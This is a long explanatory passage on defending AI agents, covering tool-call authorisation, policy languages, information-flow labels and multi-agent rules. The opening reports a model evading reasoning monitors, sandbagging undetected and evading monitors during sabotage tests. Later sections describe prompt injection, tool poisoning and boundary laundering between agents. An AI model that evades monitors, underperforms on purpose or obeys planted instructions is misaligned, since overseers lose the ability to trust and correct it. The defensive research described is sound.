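Written reasoning is also an incomplete record of how a model reaches a decision, and a model may learn to leave out what a monitor looks for. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

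OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and says that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. The drop is encouraging, but it is harder to interpret when a model has also become better at avoiding detection.

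New model designs could make the problem worse. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were concerned about Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly. They mainly worried that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

An organisation can use an agent's written reasoning to justify more caution, but not less. If the agent writes that it is copying the Orion summary to a new address because of an instruction in a document, the bank should block the email. If the agent writes that Dana belongs to the Orion team, the bank should still check the team list.

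## How is a single tool call authorised?

The tool call for the Orion email consists of a tool name, `send_email`, and arguments for the recipients, subject, body and any attachment. Rules can apply to each of these separately.

### From proposal to effect

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a harness that handles each call in five steps:

1. The harness parses the model's output into a tool name, arguments and an identifier that links later log entries to this call.
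2. If the call is malformed or names an unknown tool, the harness returns an error to the model and runs nothing.
3. Otherwise, the harness applies its rules and reaches one of three decisions: allow, ask for confirmation or deny.
4. The harness runs an allowed call. If a rule or the user has refused it, the model receives a message to that effect and can try something else.
5. The harness formats the result, removes anything the model should not receive, and adds the rest to the context window.

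For step 3, Agentao applies absolute prohibitions first, then restrictions for the current run, then the organisation's rules, and finally the defaults for the chosen mode. A general permission to send email therefore can't override a ban that applies to this task. If no rule matches, the published algorithm allows the call unless the tool itself requires confirmation. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead blocks any call that no rule allows. Blocking is the better default for an assistant that can send email, because a forgotten rule then leads to a complaint about a blocked call rather than a leak.

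An enforcement point can also change a call, for example by removing an outside address and sending the email to everyone else. The harness then has to tell the model what changed, or the model will wrongly report that everyone received the email. Refusing the call and giving a reason is usually simpler. By default, Progent returns the reason with a reminder of the user's task, so the agent can correct the call and continue.

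### An exact rule for one email

A filter has to interpret a sentence such as "send it to Dana". In the tool call, the recipient is an address in a labelled field, so a short program can simply look it up in a list and give the same answer every time.

A rule for the Orion task might read:

```
Allow send_email if:
  - every address in "to", "cc" and "bcc" belongs to a
    current member of the Orion team;
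  - there is at most one attachment, and it is a PDF;
  - the whole message is no larger than 1 MB; and
  - the call contains no other arguments except
    "subject" and "body".
Otherwise, block the call and name the condition that failed.
```

The policy engine looks up the team list itself, so the model can't add anyone to it.

| Proposed email | Decision |
|---|---|
| One-page PDF to Dana on the Orion team | Allow |
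| The same PDF to Dana in facilities | Block: recipient |
| The same PDF to the right Dana, with a hidden copy to an outside address | Block: recipient |
| The whole folder, as a 40 MB ZIP file, to the right Dana | Block: file type and size |
| No attachment, but the wrong bid price in the body, to the right Dana | Allow |

A rule that checked only the "to" field would have allowed the third email. The last condition guards against a similar gap. If the developers later add an argument for sharing a folder, the rule will block calls that use it until someone decides what to permit.

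The check is exact only if the policy engine and the mail server interpret the arguments the same way. If an address is for a mailing list, the engine has to check every member. A file name ending in ".pdf" does not prove that the file is a PDF, so the engine should inspect the file.

### Who writes the rules, and in what language?

If developers built this rule into the assistant's code, they would have to release new software whenever it changed. A policy language keeps the rules separate from the application, in a form that security staff can review.

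Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine. The harness sends the engine a description of the call as structured data. The engine combines this with other data, such as the team list, and returns a decision, which can include reasons. Cedar, developed at Amazon, is a more restricted language. Each rule permits or forbids a principal to perform an action on a resource, under stated conditions. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a matching prohibition overrides any permission. The language's restrictions allow software to analyse a whole set of rules and determine, for example, whether a change would permit anything new.

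Help Net Security's *Arcjet brings security controls and audit trails to AI agents* describes a product that applies Rego to tool calls. Customers can restrict an email tool's recipients and attachments, set limits on refunds, or list the web addresses an agent may fetch. They can also publish a new version of a policy without redeploying the application. The article is a product announcement without measurements, so it is evidence that vendors sell such rules but not of how well the rules work.

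Shi and colleagues argue that existing policy languages don't suit agents, whose needs change during a task. Progent therefore combines fixed policies, which the organisation, developers and users can each write, with a policy for each task. It checks these policies in order of priority and moves to the next only if no rule in the current one matches the call. A matching rule in the top policy is final, whether it forbids or permits the call, so a task policy can't narrow a tool that the organisation has allowed for every use.

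The paper also claims that the combined policies allow only what the fixed policy allows. But its algorithm ensures only that the task policy can't allow what the fixed policy explicitly prohibits. If the bank's fixed policy doesn't mention a tool, the task policy may allow it. The bank should therefore explicitly prohibit, in its fixed policy, anything that no task may ever do.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them. Progent includes a type checker, which can detect a rule that compares a number with text, and a program that finds overlapping conditions. Neither would detect that a rule omits the "bcc" field. An organisation also needs a set of test calls with known answers, like those in the table above. It can run each new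 version of the rules on last month's real calls before adopting it.

### Rules written for each task

A fixed email rule for the whole bank has to be broad enough for everything its staff do. Progent uses a language model to write a narrower policy from the user's request before the agent has read any outside text. For the Orion request, the first policy might allow the assistant to read the folder, search the address book and email colleagues. Once the address book returns Dana's address, the model can propose limiting the email tool to that address.

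Progent doesn't rely on the model to judge whether such a change is safe. It uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, to check whether

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Here *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the current policy allows, and *A*(*P*′) is the set that the proposed policy would allow. If every call in the new set is also in the old one, Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval. A planted instruction may cause the model to add an outside address, but the solver will detect that this broadens the policy.

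Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four settings: office work, Slack messaging, travel and banking. It pairs each of its 97 user tasks with every attacker's goal in the same setting, which gives 629 security tests. In each test, the agent encounters a planted instruction while it works on the user's task. Ordinary code, not a language model, then checks whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker's goal was met, so the planted instruction can't affect the scoring.

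With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% while largely preserving the agent's ability to complete tasks. The rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5% with Claude Sonnet 4, and from 4.8% to 0.3% with Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections. All of these models are more than a year old. Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that steered the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, because Progent is not designed to stop attacks that need no extra permissions.

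The solver contributed little to the 1.0% figure, because the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the policy to simulate a careless user. The first policy, without updates, had already cut successful attacks to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so this review might be practical for sensitive work.

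### What newer tests found

AgentDojo suits Progent because the user's request usually reveals which tools the task will need. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan as it learns more. Their own 60 tasks all require this, and take an average of 7.1 steps with 33 tools available, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo.

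| Agent's model | Tasks completed, without → with Progent | Successful attacks, without → with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% → 6.7% | 37.8% → 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% → 25.0% | 20.6% → 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0% → 13.3% | 11.9% → 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% → 3.3% | 11.9% → 0.5% |

The task figures come from runs without attacks. With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the number of completed tasks from 32 to 4. Li and colleagues found that Progent made mistakes about which tools to allow, and that these accumulated until it blocked almost every useful one. This makes the low attack rates less impressive, since blocking most tools also limits what an attacker can do.

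A second evaluation, *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), found that Progent barely reduced successful attacks. It used 90 cases in which planted text corrupts a detail of the agent's existing task, such as an amount or a recipient, rather than giving it a new task. Across five models, Progent reduced successful attacks from 17.0% to 15.4%, while the completion rate for tasks without attacks fell from 95.3% to 74.9%. In a closer analysis of two models, it blocked 8 of 116 harmful calls. These attacks use a tool that the task needs, and the agent has to find the correct value during the task, so a policy written from the request can't specify it in advance.

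A rule can stop some of these attacks if it takes the correct value from a reliable record. In one test case, a customer claims a refund of $1,074.99, but the order record authorises only $899.99. A general limit of $2,000 would allow both amounts, but a rule that looked up the order would allow only the second. The Orion rule works the same way. If a planted note in the folder gives a new address for Dana, the policy engine still checks that address against the bank's team list.

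### Tools from other organisations

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common format for connecting models to tools and data. A program called an MCP server supplies a list of tools, with each tool's name, description and permitted arguments. The harness passes this list to the model, sends the model's calls to the server and receives the results. The bank could use MCP to connect its assistant to a travel company's booking system without writing a separate connection.

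MCP's argument definitions let the bank write exact rules for tools it did not build, but the protocol does not specify which calls the bank should permit. Jin and colleagues apply the same permission check to MCP tools as to local ones.

The descriptions need checking because they enter the context window before the model calls any tool. A malicious server can hide instructions in a description, an attack known as tool poisoning. Text from the travel company could then affect how the assistant handles the Orion email, even if the analyst never books a trip. The bank should review each description, keep a copy of the approved version and suspend the tool if the description changes. It should also decide for itself which tools are read-only. Agentao blocks all other tools in its read-only mode, but a harness that accepted a server's false label would let through a tool that can make changes.

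Tool results can also contain planted instructions, but a filter can't reject every instruction, because some may be legitimate, such as a web page telling the agent to log in before it continues. Li and colleagues included helpful instructions like this in all their tasks. With ProtectAI's detector checking the results, GPT-4o completed none of the 60 tasks, even without an attack. With Prompt Guard 2, it completed 60% of the tasks without attacks but only 20.8% of the attacked cases. The rate fell because the filter discarded the whole result when it detected an injection.

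Structured results are easier to check. If the harness expects an email address and the address book returns a paragraph, the harness can reject the paragraph. It still has to check that a valid address belongs to the right person.

### Free text, code and sequences

The Orion rule doesn't limit what the email's body may contain. An email to the right Dana can still include a wrong price, a harmful link or a secret from another deal. In 38 of the 90 cases that Zhang and colleagues wrote, the harm lay in free text of this kind. The bank can run a classifier on the body, but the classifier will make errors, as any check on prose does. Or it can replace the email tool with one that takes only a document number and a staff number. The bank can then check both arguments exactly, but the assistant can no longer add a covering note.

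Tools that run code are harder to restrict. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose only tool runs a shell command, which is a typed instruction to the computer's operating system. The agents use it to read files, install software and contact outside services. A rule on the tool's name has to allow all of these or none, and the argument is hard to check because it is itself a small program. A list of forbidden commands will miss other ways of achieving the same effect, but a list of permitted commands can work for a narrow job, unless one of those commands can run further code. For broader work, the organisation has to use a sandbox to limit what the commands can do.

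Like permissions, exact argument rules can allow calls that are harmful only in combination. For example, if the assistant reads the Orion folder and then searches for flights through the travel company's tool, its search could reveal the client's name. To block the search for that reason, the policy engine needs a record of what the assistant has already read.

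## How can a rule depend on what the agent did earlier?

Suppose an analyst on the Orion team is allowed to open the project folder and to email people outside the bank. If the assistant opens the folder for her and then sends an outside email, the email may leak the bid price. This can't happen if the assistant sends the email first, because it hasn't read the folder yet.

A rule can distinguish these cases only if it uses the path, which is the sequence of steps the agent has taken in a task, including each step's inputs and outputs. For example, the bank could block outside email once the assistant has read a restricted file.

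### A score for the next step

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a general form for such rules. Each policy is a function that returns a score from 0 to 1:

π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ)

*A* is the agent, with registered details such as its owner and purpose. *P* is the agent's path so far, *s* is the action the agent proposes, and Σ is a shared state that records relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. Kaptein and colleagues intend the score to be the probability that the action violates the policy. The same inputs must always give the same score so an auditor can repeat the calculation.

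Ordinary access control is a special case that ignores what the agent did earlier. An instruction in a system prompt is not a policy in this sense, because it can't stop an action.

A path can run to thousands of steps, so the policy engine keeps a session state of a few values instead of rereading it each time. Suppose the assistant has read the Orion folder and has taken ten steps when it proposes to email the summary to an outside address:

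| Value in the session state | Before the email | How the rule uses it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sensitivity read so far | 3, where the maximum is 4 | For an outside message, divide by the maximum | 0.75 |
| Steps taken | 10, where the limit is 50 | Divide by the limit | 0.20 |

The engine combines the scores by multiplying their complements and subtracting the product from one:

*v* = 1 − (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.20) = 1 − 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.80

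The result is supposed to be the probability that the email violates at least one policy. Depending on how high this probability is, the engine can allow the action, pause it for a person's approval, or end the task.

For these two rules, the session state is as good as the full path. But if the bank adds a rule about which clients' files the assistant has opened, the session state for tasks already under way will have no record of the files already opened.

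### Testing the formula

The 0.75 depends on how many sensitivity levels the bank defines, so it is not a measured probability. If the bank added a fifth level above the others, the same email would score 3/5, or 0.60, and the total would fall to 0.68, although the risk would be unchanged. The step-count score of 0.20 is even harder to interpret as a probability. An email sent after ten steps is within the limit of 50, so its probability of violating that rule is zero.

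The formula also assumes that violations of different policies are independent. Suppose the email also scores 0.75 on another rule because the summary names the client, and the two 0.75 rules are always violated together. The true probability that at least one of them is violated is 0.75, but the formula gives 0.94. Without knowing how violations overlap, we can say only that the probability is between the largest score and the sum of the scores, capped at 1. For scores of 0.75 and 0.20, the range is 0.75 to 0.95.

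Small scores add up quickly too. Ten policies that each return 0.05 give 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 0.40. That would be correct for ten independent, measured risks. But if the scores only express mild caution, the engine may stop an action that no single policy would have stopped. Kaptein and colleagues write that the total does not grow artificially with the number of policies, but they later list this growth as an open problem. They recommend that organisations log a new policy's scores for a while before acting on them.

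To limit risk across the organisation, they propose a cap on the expected total of the scores at each task's last step. This creates another problem, because the total can miss a leak at an earlier step. If the assistant emails the Orion folder to an outsider and then tells the analyst that it has finished, the last step sends nothing outside the bank, so the rule about outside messages would add nothing to the total even though the task had leaked the bid.

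Kaptein and colleagues report no experiment. Two of the three work at Kyvvu, a company developing a policy engine of this design. In Kyvvu's engine, the scores indicate severity, not probability. Turning them into probabilities would require a large collection of past tasks in which someone had marked the real violations.

Most of these problems disappear if every rule returns 0 or 1, as Kaptein and colleagues expect most rules to do in practice. A single 1 then makes the total 1, whatever the other scores are. For example, a rule could return 1 for any outside email until the session state records that a person has approved it. The bank can therefore use path-dependent rules without relying on the formula.

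A more basic weakness is that the session state records what the assistant has read but not what it is about to send. If the assistant reads the Orion folder and then asks the travel company for train times, the enquiry scores 0.75 even if it contains nothing from the folder. If the assistant instead emails the summary to Dana in facilities, the rule returns 0 because she works inside the bank. To get both cases right, the bank has to track the data itself.

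### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and passes the restrictions on to anything derived from it. The approach is much older than language models. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces it to work by Denning in 1976. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents with labels for two properties:

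- **Confidentiality:** who may read the data. If the assistant combines two sources, only people who may read both may read the result.
- **Integrity:** whether the data is trusted, or an outsider might have tampered with it. If any source is untrusted, so is the result.

Suppose the assistant writes the summary from the Orion folder, which includes documents from outside the bank, and follows the bank's template for briefing notes:

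| Data | Permitted readers | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing-note template | All staff | Yes |
| Orion folder | The analyst, Dana on the Orion team, and Priya | No |
| Summary | The analyst, Dana on the Orion team, and Priya | No |

The policy engine checks these labels before each tool call. A confidentiality rule allows the assistant to send data only if every recipient may read it, so the engine would block an email to Dana in facilities. An integrity rule allows an action with real consequences only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to take it.

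The bank needs both rules because they protect against different people. With only the confidentiality rule, a planted instruction could still make the assistant email Priya when nobody had asked it to. With only the integrity rule, the analyst could tell the assistant to send the folder to an outsider, because Costa and colleagues assume the user is trusted. In later tests on AgentDojo, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues allowed an outgoing message if it satisfied either rule (*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026). That is reasonable if the only danger is text planted by a stranger, but not for a bank that also worries about leaks by its own staff.

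Labels are hard to apply precisely to a language model's output, because anything in the context window may influence it and the software can't reliably determine which parts did. The safe default is to give the output the combined label of the whole context. Once the assistant has read the Orion folder, even its enquiry about train times has the folder's label, so the engine blocks it. The assistant also can't send any email under the integrity rule, because its context now contains untrusted text.

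### How CaMeL and FIDES keep the context clean

Willison's Dual LLM pattern avoids this by dividing the work between two models. A planner can call tools but never receives untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads the text but can't call tools.

CaMeL builds on this pattern. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Based on the accounts in *CaMeLoT* (2026) and by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, it would handle the Orion request as follows:

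1. The planner receives the analyst's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short Python program that opens the folder, has the quarantined model summarise it, looks up Dana's address and sends the email.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the folder's text in a variable, whose contents the planner never receives.
3. The quarantined model writes the summary, which the interpreter stores in another variable.
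4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from and who may read it. The summary inherits the folder's restrictions.
5. Before the email goes out, a policy compares the recipient with the summary's permitted readers and allows or denies the call.

A line hidden in the folder can spoil the summary, but it can't add an email to a program the planner has already written. It can at most affect which of the program's existing branches the interpreter follows. But the planner has to anticipate what the tools will return. If it writes no branch for an address book that lists two Danas, the program may fail or choose the wrong one. The planner also can't plan for a request such as "do what the lawyers' note asks", because the actions depend on a note it isn't allowed to read.

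FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is more flexible. It hides a value from the planner only if the value's label is stricter than that of the planner's context. The planner can open a hidden value, but its context then takes on the value's label, and the engine may block later actions as a result.

The planner can also ask the quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether any email requests a meeting. A "yes" or "no" cannot contain a planted instruction, so an organisation may decide to let the planner use it. Secrets need more care because several answers together can reveal one. Ten yes-or-no answers can identify any bid price from 1p to 1,024p (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so the bank would have to limit the number of questions about the same secret. The version of FIDES that Costa and colleagues tested did not restrict answers to a fixed set.

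### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. These are the percentages of tasks that each agent completed when there were no attacks:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Simple planner with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

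Average task completion, weighted by the number of tasks in each setting, fell from about 82% without protection to 52% with FIDES. Costa and colleagues also report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner, but that planner was subject to the same label checks.

The rules are meant to prevent some of the lost tasks. Many banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

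Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against the unprotected agent and none against FIDES, which uses label checks. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three against FIDES, but they excluded these after inspecting them by hand. Across the different planners, one of their reasons for excluding cases was that the policy permitted the action. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, though planted text may still have affected what the agent did.

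Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that this comparison overstates the drawbacks of protection. The unprotected agent in the benchmark never stops for approval, whereas many real products ask a person before most consequential actions. They therefore measured the share of tasks an agent could complete without any approval. With the model o3-mini, an agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3%, and FIDES completed 50.1%. Their system, PRUDENTIA, reached 59.1% by giving the FIDES planner information about the labels and rules so that it could plan around them.

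With labels, an agent can therefore do less than an unsupervised one, but more by itself than one that keeps asking for approval. The second comparison is more relevant to a bank that would not let an agent send confidential documents unsupervised.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a text, which relabels it as trusted. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. But the user then has nine fewer chances to notice a planted instruction among the jobs, so they have to read the whole list carefully. Kolluri and colleagues did not test how well people do this. They assumed users would approve every necessary call in a successful task.

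CaMeL reduces task completion less with newer models, but the drop is still considerable. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a benchmark in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. When every agent ran CaMeL, task completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Small models can fail at most tasks under CaMeL. In *CapLite* (2026), it stopped every attack on an agent that used Granite-4.2-8B, but the agent completed fewer than 10% of its tasks.

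The strongest models also have less to gain from CaMeL on current tests. Without CaMeL, attacks on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to a model may do better than the benchmark's fixed attacks. Since the measured improvement is small, the main reason to use CaMeL with such models is what its design rules out.

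### Information that no label follows

Suppose the analyst tells the assistant, "If the Orion bid is above 400p, invite Dana in facilities to lunch." The invitation contains no text from the folder, but anyone who knows the instruction can infer from it that the bid is above 400p. Security researchers call this an implicit flow. Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to control only explicit flows, in which the data itself moves, because blocking implicit ones would rule out too many ordinary actions.

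*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested how much this matters by comparing FIDES with another tracker, NeuroTaint, on 400 scenarios. FIDES missed 23 of 40 implicit flows, while NeuroTaint missed 3. FIDES also wrongly flagged 94 of 140 cases where no data had passed from the source to the action, compared with 1 for NeuroTaint. But in a group of 14 cases with several sources or overlapping topics, NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 and FIDES flagged 9. The same researchers built NeuroTaint and the test set, so the size of its lead needs independent confirmation. FIDES's false alarms are still a plausible result of giving every output the label of its whole context.

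### When everything becomes restricted

Labels can also spread until they are useless, a problem known as label creep. Suppose the assistant keeps one context for the analyst's whole working day. In the morning it reads the Orion folder, which the analyst, Dana and Priya may read. At noon it reads the file for another deal, which only the analyst and Tom may read. Only the analyst may read both, so from then on the assistant can't send anything to anyone else, even a message unrelated to either deal.

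Starting a new context for each task or keeping the files in variables would help. The arrangement of agents matters too. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of random tasks divided among several agents. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced a high-sensitivity label or ran under one, which they assumed a strict policy might block.

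Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly, because sensitive information didn't pass through other agents on the way. Using more agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them also reduced the spread. But more agents mean more channels to monitor. If every agent can communicate with every other, five agents have 10 channels and 20 agents have 190.

Gregory and colleagues conclude that design can reduce the loss but can't prevent it. The simulation partly guaranteed this result, since it had no way to remove a label. It also used no language model, so the size of the effect in a working system remains unknown.

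Any lasting solution therefore needs safe ways to relax labels. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a way to relax integrity labels without involving a person. A fixed program compares an untrusted value with an expectation derived from trusted information and relabels the value as trusted only if the two match, much as the bank checks Dana's address against the team list. An attacker could make the check fail but couldn't get a value of their choosing accepted.

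Relaxing confidentiality is harder, because whether the bank may release a fact often depends on the situation. Once the takeover is public, the bank can change the folder's label and let everyone read the price. Before then, someone has to decide whether a lawyer outside the team needs to know it. For this reason, Kolluri and colleagues left automatic release out of PRUDENTIA and had the user approve each message.

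### Rules that span two agents

Labels work only if agents keep them when passing work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three agents that all ran CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the database, a coordinating agent had the records summarised, and a third sent the messages. Someone had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address as well.

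The planted text did not affect the plans of the first two agents. But the coordinating agent put the summary inside its instructions to the third agent, whose planner treated everything it received as a trusted request. The planner therefore added the outside email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to the next.

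Their remedy is to send instructions and data through separate channels. The software keeps any text from a tool out of the instruction channel and passes data on with its labels attached. On their version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with the separate channels. Most of the reduction came from ordinary CaMeL. Attacks written specifically to exploit the boundary might succeed more often. On the benchmark with four specialists, the separate channels reduced task completion by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

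The tests had no rules about who may read the data. Such a rule could have blocked the outside email, but only if the third agent received the summary's label as well as its text.

Some rules concern what several agents do together. Banks maintain information barriers to keep staff who advise on takeovers from sharing secrets with staff who trade shares. Suppose the Orion assistant sends its summary to a research agent, which then asks the trading desk's agent about the target company's shares. Each agent may be allowed to take its own step, but the traders learn from the question which company to watch.

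Kaptein and colleagues handle this with the shared state, which records that an agent has received material from one side of a barrier. A policy then returns 1 if the agent's next action involves the other side. A single agent's path can contain enough information to apply this rule, although Kaptein and colleagues write that it never does. If the Orion assistant had questioned the trading agent itself, its own path would have included both steps. But the research agent's path contains only a message from another agent, so the shared state has to mark the research agent as being on the advisory side when the summary arrives. Similarly, when an agent delegates work and receives the result, its record should take on at least the highest sensitivity and any barrier marks from the delegated task.

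The bank also has to decide whether to mark the whole assistant or each task. An assistant that served every department would soon have handled material from both sides, so if the bank marked the whole assistant, the rule would block it for everyone. Marking each task separately avoids this, provided the assistant carries nothing over from one task to another.

Kyvvu also takes a short time to update its shared state everywhere, so it may miss violations when many agents work at once, as Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge. If the record of the Orion summary took half a second to reach every part of the policy engine, the research agent could question the trading agent in the meantime. The bank could make barrier checks wait for the latest record and let less sensitive rules use a slightly older copy.

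## How are the checks combined into one decision?

When the assistant proposes the Orion email, the bank may need to check the analyst's permissions, Dana's address, the text of the summary and what the assistant has already read. The bank can leave each check to a separate product and send the email if none of them blocks it. Or it can give all the facts to one policy engine, which makes one decision and directs the enforcement points.

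### Separate products

Tallam calls the first arrangement federated enforcement and says it is the most common. Firewalls, login systems and content scanners usually belong to different departments, and each has its own rules and logs.

Suppose the bank has three such products. The document store checks whether the analyst may open the folder, and the mail system checks whether she may write to the address. A content scanner blocks deal terms in any email that leaves the bank.

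| Proposed email | Document store | Mail system | Content scanner | Result | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary to Dana on the Orion team | Allow | Allow | Allow | Sent | Send |
| Summary to Dana in facilities | Allow | Allow | Allow | Sent | Block |
| Summary to an outside lawyer on the Orion team | Allow | Allow | Block | Blocked | Send |

Every product applies its rule correctly, but two of the three results are wrong because no product has both the source of the summary and the team list. A stricter scanner that also blocked deal terms inside the bank would stop the second email, but also the first. A single engine with both facts gets all three right by requiring every recipient to have access to the documents the summary is based on.

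The bank could fix this case by passing the folder's label to the mail system. But the next rule might depend on what the assistant read earlier, which would require another connection between products. Separate products do have one advantage, since a mistake in a shared engine affects everything the engine controls.

### One decision, five planes

Tallam's architecture has one plane that decides and four that carry out the decision:

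- The reasoning plane is a policy engine with a session state. Despite its name, it applies fixed rules.
- The network plane controls which services the agent may contact.
- The identity plane issues credentials for the permissions that the engine has approved.
- The endpoint plane checks that the agent is running on an approved machine or in an approved environment.
- The data plane controls which documents and fields the agent may use. In networking, the same term means the layer that carries traffic.

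For each proposed action *a*, the engine considers the principal, the agent's plan, the session state and earlier decisions. It returns:

*D*(*a*) = (*o*, *P*_network, *P*_identity, *P*_endpoint, *P*_data, *e*)

Here *o* is the outcome, each *P* is an instruction to one of the four enforcement planes, and *e* is the start of the audit record. Each plane reports whether it carried out its instruction, and the system adds these reports to the record.

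If an instruction conflicts with a plane's own rules, the plane reports a failure and the action stops. The bank therefore keeps some of the protection that separate products provide. If the engine mistakenly approved an outside address, a ban in the mail system would still stop the email. But the content scanner would also keep blocking the lawyer's email until the bank changed the scanner's rule.

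To save time, an organisation can let some planes finish checking after the system has acted, and have the system reverse the action if a check fails. That might suit a change to a draft. The system must finish every check before it sends an email, because it can't undo the sending.

### More than allow or deny

Tallam defines six outcomes besides plain permission and refusal:

| Outcome | What the engine does | In the Orion example |
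|---|---|---|
| Pause | Holds the action until a condition is settled | Recheck whether the analyst is still on the team |
| Escalate | Sends the decision to a person or a higher authority | Ask the head of the deal team about a new recipient |
| Narrow | Lets the agent continue with fewer permissions | Remove outside email once the assistant has read the folder |
| Modify | Changes the action before it happens | Replace the client's telephone number with a tag |
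| Defer | Waits for another system to confirm something, up to a deadline | Wait for a check on the machine running the assistant |
| Roll back | Returns to an earlier point and reverses what it can | Delete a draft saved in the wrong folder |

Pausing and deferring both hold an action until some condition is met, so an organisation could treat them as one outcome. Modifying an action can leave the assistant with a false account of what it did, because in Tallam's definition the agent continues as if it had written the changed version itself.

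Whether an action can be rolled back depends on the other systems involved. Tallam proposes classifying actions in advance by whether they can be reversed, and requiring explicit authorisation for those that can't. The bank can also make some actions easier to reverse, for example by having the assistant email a link to the summary instead of attaching it. The bank can then withdraw access later, although Dana may already have read the summary.

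### From login to audit record

The analyst signs in, and the identity provider issues her token. The engine records that the assistant is acting for her and calculates which permissions they both have. Tallam then identifies seven points at which the engine can intervene. Every tool call can pass through all seven, but here the first three concern the folder and the rest concern the email:

1. **Plan formation:** the assistant plans to open the folder, write a summary, look up Dana and send the email. The engine confirms that the plan needs only permissions that the analyst and assistant share.
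2. **Context retrieval:** the document store limits the search to files the analyst may read, before any text reaches the model.
3. **Tool selection:** the assistant chooses the tool that reads the folder. The engine allows this but narrows the assistant's permissions, so that it can email only members of the Orion team for the rest of the session.
4. **Argument generation:** the address book has returned two Danas, so the engine has the analyst choose one. It also replaces the client's telephone number in the summary with a tag.
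5. **Action commit:** this is the last chance to stop the email. The engine checks Dana's team membership, and the four planes supply a short-lived credential, open the connection to the mail server, check the assistant's machine and confirm the summary's label.
6. **Output return:** the mail server replies, and the engine checks the reply for planted text before the assistant reads it.
7. **Audit emission:** the system seals a record of who acted, on whose authority, with which data and under which rules. The record also includes the engine's changes and the reports from the four planes.

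Even a routine task can need several outcomes. In Tallam's example, an agent only has to retrieve a quarterly report, but the engine both narrows its permissions and modifies its request.

Existing harnesses don't support all of this. Tallam notes that every harness allows intervention at action commit, but few allow it at plan formation, which he considers the most powerful point. An organisation can begin with action commit and add earlier points as its software allows. For the Orion email, a check at action commit provides much of the protection, because the recipient and attachment are fixed by then. It would help less if a search had already put the wrong documents in the context window.

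### What the tests measured

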